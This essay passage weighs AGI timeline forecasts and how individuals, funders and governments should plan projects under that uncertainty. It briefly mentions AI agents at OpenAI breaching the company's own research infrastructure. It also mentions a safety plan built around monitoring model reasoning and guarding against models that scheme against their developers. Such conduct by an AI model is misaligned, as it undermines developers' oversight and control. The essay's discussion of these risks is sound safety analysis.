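| AI speeds up research less before it automates coding | About 2 years |
| New estimates, mostly of the time-horizon trend | About 1 year |
| Slower growth in compute and research staff | About 1 year |
| Research needs compute for experiments | About 1 year |

The first of these came partly from a bug. The old model also assumed, without its builders noticing, that software doesn't get harder to improve. If experienced forecasters can be wrong by five years for such reasons, allowing only a few months for unknown mistakes is too little.

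The allowance need not always make the forecast later. Lifland justified his adjustment by pointing to an earlier one. The April 2025 model had put the superhuman coder in December 2028, he had moved that to 2030 on instinct, and he later thought 2030 looked more accurate. He repeated this argument in August 2026. By November the whole group expected the Superhuman AI Researcher, a harder milestone, during 2027. If they are right, the model's original date was too late, and his adjustment increased the error.

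Nikola's median forecast, which assumes no deliberate slowdown, also returned to where it started. It had moved from about the end of 2027 to the end of 2029, and on 17 November 2026 it moved back, mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic. Someone who had allowed only for unknown obstacles would have missed this surprise, because it shortened the timeline.

Forecasters can leave room for surprises in both directions. In December 2025 Kokotajlo kept his median but widened his forecast on both sides. He gave a 9% chance that things would "go crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that there would still be no AGI in 2050. Halstead did something similar for the period between the Automated Coder and top-expert-dominating AI. Halstead gave this period a minimum length in some simulations, to represent unknown bottlenecks, and a maximum of two, five or ten years in most, because AI might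 speed up chip design and production in ways the model leaves out. Lifland mentions that a company with a vast AI workforce could also speed up progress by switching to kinds of research that need fewer experiments.

Adding both sorts of surprise to the worked example, in series, shows why they don't simply cancel out. Suppose there is a 15% chance of an unknown obstacle that costs ten years, and a 25% chance of an unknown advance that halves the time to AGI, whatever that would have been:

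| What the forecast includes | AGI within 3 years | Median arrival | Ten years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three known obstacles | 34% | 5 years | 16% |
| Also an unknown obstacle | 29% | 6 years | 28% |
| Also an unknown advance | 35% | 5 years | 22% |

The advance brings the median back to five years, but the chance of a long wait stays higher than it was at the start, because an obstacle can add decades and an advance can't save more than the time that remains. Forecasters who allow for unknown advances and obstacles should therefore extend the late end of their range more than the early end, even if their median doesn't move.

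## What is lost by preparing for the wrong date?

A forecaster can give a range of dates, but a student choosing a degree or a government drafting a law has to commit years of work before anyone knows which date is right.

Many people who work on AI safety say they should prepare for the early date even if it is less likely. If they prepared for AGI in three years and it took ten, they would have seven more years to adjust, but if they prepared for ten and it arrived in three, their work would be half-finished when the world needed it.

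### The case for preparing early

Herd thought engineers could add AI's missing abilities quickly, and warned against assuming "that we have spare time to solve alignment adequately to survive". He expected obstacles, but thought it unwise to count on them taking long to overcome.

The argument doesn't require short timelines. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, gives 2038 as his median estimate for the arrival of transformative AI. In *Broad timelines* he imagines a mayor who learns that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The mayor would be irresponsible to carry on as usual just because the experts also think the volcano could stay quiet. Ord thinks waiting for certainty would fail too, because the uncertainty will probably last until the AI arrives, and by then only crude responses will be left.

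In his debate with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Abram Demski gave a reason why lost time matters more for safety than for other research. People trying to make AI more capable can try again after each failure, but those trying to make a superintelligent AI safe may not survive the first problem they miss.

Sarma and colleagues compare what happens if governments prepare too late or too early. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, companies may release dangerous systems without safeguards. If it arrives in 2050, a government that started in the 2020s has paid early for testing facilities, trained staff and monitoring, all of which it could use anyway.

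### Plans for a three-year world

In a December 2024 post, Nikola Jurkovic advises people who expect AGI in three years to plan year by year and include only what has to happen before AGI, since AGI can do the rest. He also suggests looking for shortcuts. For example, someone who plans to spend a year at an ordinary machine-learning company to earn the credentials for a job at an AGI company should consider applying to the AGI company now. He advises researchers outside AGI companies to multiply a project's importance by the chance that one of those companies will use the result.

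Some of the advice depended on a detailed forecast. Jurkovic expected the American government to lock down the AI companies in late 2026, almost to the point of nationalising them, and therefore told readers to stay eligible for a security clearance by avoiding drugs, debt and unnecessary foreign contacts. The companies have instead signed a voluntary accord. Even if Jurkovic is right about the date of AGI, this advice prepared people for the wrong circumstances.

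Marius Hobbhahn, in *What's the short timeline plan?*, asked what to tell a company that sincerely expects to build AGI by 2027 and will accept a delay of three months at most. He assumed that nobody would make a breakthrough in alignment or agree to stop racing, so his plan uses only existing tools. His priorities included:

- keeping the reasoning that models write out readable, and making sure that it reflects the real reasons for what they do
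- running other programs that watch this reasoning, and the models' actions, for signs of trouble
- building safeguards that would work even if a model were scheming, which means secretly working against its developers
- protecting the weights from theft

Hobbhahn wrote that a plan without all his top priorities would very likely end in catastrophe. One reader thought this was too strong because readable reasoning and good monitoring might be enough to catch the first scheming model. Hobbhahn agreed that he should have just called the risk unacceptable. Another reader pointed out that Hobbhahn's plan gives governments almost nothing to do, and that a plan built around government oversight would look very different.

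Security is the clearest example of why the date matters. Hobbhahn thought a company probably couldn't put the strongest known protections in place within two or three years. Some take years to develop and won't feel urgent until AI is about to automate the company's research, so a company will have them in time only if it starts early. He thought even a 10% chance of such short timelines was enough to require a plan. OpenAI's own agents breached its research infrastructure, which suggests that this work would have been worth doing even though AGI hasn't arrived.

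In a newer post, Jurkovic puts the median date for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 and sets a much tighter deadline, arguing that in many scenarios only a pause or severe slowdown within six to 12 months would prevent a catastrophe. Jurkovic therefore says people without technical skills should press AI companies or California's government for a pause or slowdown, or the federal government if a much more serious AI incident happens first. Jurkovic thinks most of these people are currently doing work that will help too late.

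### What early preparation can cost

Someone who prepares for too early a date has time to adjust, but may not use it. Benson-Tilsen, who expects a long wait for AGI, thinks that people trying to prevent an AI catastrophe put far too much effort into plans that help only if AGI comes within ten years. Nearly everyone turns down the decades-long projects he proposes because they expect AGI sooner. He hopes that if the world is still here in a few years, these people will regret neglecting slow projects, but he fears they will say "This time for sure!" and make another short plan. If AGI takes 12 years, someone who always plans three years ahead will complete four plans and never start a ten-year project, even though there was time for one.

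One of his examples is research into raising human intelligence. If alignment is too hard for people today but more intelligent people could solve it, having those people a year sooner would be worth almost as much as AGI coming a year later.

False alarms also damage credibility. Ord says most people treat a named year as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining" that nothing has happened. He expects some of these complaints in 2027, because so many journalists reported *AI 2027* as a firm prediction. If AGI then arrives in 2035, the people who understand the danger best may no longer have the public's trust.

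Governments can also act too early. Sarma and colleagues warn that badly designed rules favour large companies, which can afford to comply, and discourage some research, though nobody will ever be able to measure how much. They add that the asymmetry argument, taken to extremes, can justify almost any amount of spending, because a large enough catastrophe makes every further precaution look worthwhile.

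Individuals who prepare for AGI in three years risk using up resources they can't get back. Someone who spends all their savings in that time, or works to exhaustion, has little to offer in the fourth year. Jurkovic also warned against this in the first post, because people will need their health and judgement most when AI is advancing fastest.

The asymmetry therefore seems strong for better security or model testing, which keep most of their value if AGI arrives later than expected. It is much weaker for publicly predicting a year for AGI or abandoning a career.

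### Can people achieve more if AGI comes soon?

Another argument for short-term work is that each person can make more difference if AGI arrives early, because few others are working on the problem and the danger is greater. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) objects that this leaves out half of the calculation. Preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future would otherwise go well:

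value of the work = reduction in the chance of a takeover × value of the future without a takeover

Two Forethought researchers separately estimated the second factor for worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Both gave 2035 the highest value, which was 1.29 times the 2027 value in one estimate and 1.54 times in the other. They thought an early date made it more likely that a few people would seize power, and that a late one gave authoritarian governments more influence. Leaving aside how likely each date is, these estimates favor focusing on 2027 only if people could reduce the risk of a takeover about 1.3 to 1.5 times as much in that world as in the 2035 one.

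Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start work immediately may well meet that condition. Funders probably don't, because spending tens of billions of dollars well takes time. Their resources could also grow. The effective altruism community, which supports much of this work, has grown by 10 to 25% a year. Eight more years at that rate would make it two to six times as large.

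The estimates are weak. The researchers call several of them "illegible guesses" and say they might easily have put 2027 first on a different day. Their formula is more useful because it shows why even a larger reduction in risk isn't enough to decide which date to work towards.

People also disagree about how much anyone can change in a short time. A reader asked Jurkovic whether the outcome was already settled if AGI was so close. Jurkovic replied that a close date may make the problem harder to solve, but that each newcomer then adds a larger share of the total effort. Benson-Tilsen, however, thinks nobody will solve alignment within five years, and that people who can't help on that timescale should work on something that would help in 20 or 50 years.

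### A one-year project or a five-year project?

Suppose someone has to choose between two projects. A five-year project is worth 10 if AGI takes longer than five years and nothing otherwise. A one-year project is worth 5 either way. If *p* is the chance of AGI within five years, the long project is worth 10 × (1 − *p*) on average, so the two are equal when *p* is 50%. In general:

break-even chance = 1 − (value of short project / value of long project)

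The break-even point moves a lot with the payoffs:

| Value of the five-year project if AGI is late | Value if AGI comes first | Choose the one-year project if the chance of AGI within five years is above |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 17% |
| 10 | 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 2 | 63% |
| 20 | 0 | 75% |
| 50 | 0 | 90% |

Ord applied this reasoning to writing a book, which takes about five years from the first plan to any real influence. He puts the chance of transformative AI in that time at about one in five, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. He used to think it was too late to write another book, but now believes he gave that argument too much weight. He guesses that when a person's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for the possible arrival of transformative AI.

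The third row covers projects that are useful even if unfinished. Nesov points out in *Short Timelines don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that researchers with AI assistance, or AI alone, could take over an incomplete line of research. They can do so only if somebody has already described it clearly enough to hand over, which is a reason to start even with no hope of finishing.

The example is too generous to the five-year project in one respect. Someone who finishes a one-year project can start another, and could complete five in the same time. The next table shows how good the long project then has to be. It assumes that AGI is equally likely in each year if it hasn't already come, and that only projects finished before AGI count:

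| Chance of AGI within five years | One-year projects that the five-year project must be worth |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5 |
| 20% | 5.5 |
| 50% | 6.7 |
| 80% | 10.5 |

A 50% chance of AGI within five years raises the bar for the long project by only about a third compared with no chance. Unless AGI is very likely to come soon, the quality of the long project matters more than when AGI arrives.

Some long projects easily meet this threshold because they keep growing. In 2009, Ord co-founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income. It now has more than 10,000 members, and he credits it with thousands of times the effect he would have had alone. Most new organisations never grow like that, so his result is a poor estimate of what other founders will achieve.

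### Why a group should prepare for several dates

A group can divide its people between the two projects. If the payoffs of ten people simply add up and AGI has a 50% chance of coming within five years, every division yields 50 on average. But if all ten choose the five-year project, the group gets either 100 or nothing, while an even split gives it either 75 or 25. A group that needs to avoid ending up with nothing should prefer the split.

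A mixture also raises the average if extra people help less and less. Suppose that the value of each kind of work grows with the square root of the number of people doing it, so that four people achieve twice as much as one:

| Chance of AGI within five years | Best division (five-year / one-year) | Average value | Average value if everyone chooses the better project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7 / 3 | 29.8 | 25.3 |
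| 50% | 5 / 5 | 22.4 | 15.8 |
| 60% | 4 / 6 | 20.2 | 15.8 |
| 80% | 1 / 9 | 17.0 | 15.8 |

At 60%, a person who compares the projects in isolation will choose the one-year project, worth 5, over the long project, worth 4. If all ten do this, nobody works on the long project and the group loses more than a fifth of what it could have achieved. Benson-Tilsen complains that funders do the same. Even if they are right about the date, they each fund the top few items on the same list, and slow projects get nothing.

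In an interview with Wiblin (2026), Ord proposed that people specialise, with different people working towards different dates. He accepted that short-term work is more concrete and more neglected, and that it prepares for the time when society is least ready, but he rejected blanket advice to take only projects that produce results within a year or two. He thinks governments give too little weight to AI arriving soon, while specialists may be giving it too much. That seems right, so advice to take short timelines more seriously can be good for a minister but bad for a safety researcher.

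### How lead times change the choice

The lead time of a project is how long it takes before it is of any use. If AGI is equally likely in each year until it arrives, then

chance of finishing before AGI = 2^(−lead time / median wait for AGI)

The lead times in this table are rough:

| Work | Lead time | Chance of finishing if the median is 3 years | If the median is 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools for monitoring AI agents | 1 year | 79% | 93% |
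| The strongest protection for weights | 3 years | 50% | 81% |
| A doctorate or a book | 5 years | 31% | 71% |
| A law like the EU's AI Act | 7 years | 20% | 62% |
| A new research field | 10 years | 10% | 50% |
| Raising human intelligence | 20 years or more | 1% or less | 25% or less |

One-year projects have nearly the same value under either forecast, so people who disagree about when AGI will arrive can still agree about them. The disagreement matters most for the slowest projects. Someone who gives both forecasts equal weight should put the chance of finishing a ten-year project in time at 30%, compared with 10% for someone who holds the short forecast.

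Researchers can often reorder an agenda so that it produces something usable every year. If AGI then arrives earlier than they expected, they lose only the later results. Training is harder to divide up, because a doctoral student who starts now will finish in about 2031. An organisation that expects AGI by 2029 would do better to retrain experienced engineers. Forethought thinks that recruiting school pupils and undergraduates is worth much less if AI research becomes automated by 2027 than if that happens in 2035 or later.

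Laws can take years to take effect even when legislators agree. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its postponed rules for high-risk systems will start to apply more than six and a half years later. Legislators could shorten the wait by setting up an agency and hiring its staff now, but letting it use its strongest powers only when AI reaches a stated level of ability. Sarma and colleagues recommend something similar for unemployment. Payments can wait until people lose their jobs, but retraining programmes and better unemployment insurance take years to set up.

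How hard a career decision is to reverse matters as much as its lead time. Applying to an AI company takes a few days, so almost any chance of early AGI justifies it for someone who wants the job. Leaving a doctorate halfway through is much harder to undo. Before leaving, a student should have either good evidence of an early date or a job that would be worth taking even if AGI took 20 years.

### Actions for either date, and signs that should change a plan

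Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments start with measures that would be useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or under a new paradigm. These include hiring technical experts, learning to test AI systems, tracking what they can do, and setting up forums for international coordination. They admit that much of this would come too late on the shortest credible timelines, so they would begin with the quickest measures. For an AI company, better monitoring and protection of model weights would also be useful in all these cases.

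They would tie other decisions to different kinds of evidence. Security rules should be based on what a model can do in tests before release, and should assume the earlier of the plausible dates. Support for research and training should continue regardless of the forecasts, because stopping and restarting is expensive. Help for workers can follow changes in jobs, wages and productivity.

Two of their suggested signs are specific enough to check:

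| Sign that a long timeline needs revising | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI can complete software projects of several weeks on its own | Arguably reached, since AI has translated a very large program into another language |
| AI substantially automates more than half of AI research | Arguably reached at OpenAI if measured by time worked, but people still set the direction |

Anyone whose plan depends on AGI being decades away should therefore review it now. Sarma and colleagues don't want such signs to trigger automatic responses. AI has already passed professional exams and other thresholds that once seemed remarkable, and none alone changed policy much. But a sign is easy to explain away if nobody has committed to responding to it, so it helps to write down beforehand which decision to reopen if it appears.

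A plan should also include signs that would justify a later date. Good candidates are a marked slowdown in the growth of computing power from 2028, time horizons that take much longer to double, and several more years without real progress on continual learning.

The opposite mistake is to react to every piece of news. Someone who started a doctorate when Jurkovic's forecast slipped by two years in February 2026, and left when it moved earlier again in November, would have lost most of a year. *Enough about AI timelines*, an essay in favour of pausing AI, criticises people who change strategy whenever a new model comes out, and recommends choosing work that makes sense on any timeline. One reader only partly agreed, and thought the real mistake was planning around a median year instead of the whole range of dates.

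The break-even formula can be used to identify which changes in a forecast should change a plan. If a five-year project is worth four times as much as the best short alternative, the break-even point is a 75% chance of AGI within five years. A rise in that chance from 30% to 60% would be a big change in the forecast, but no reason to abandon the project.
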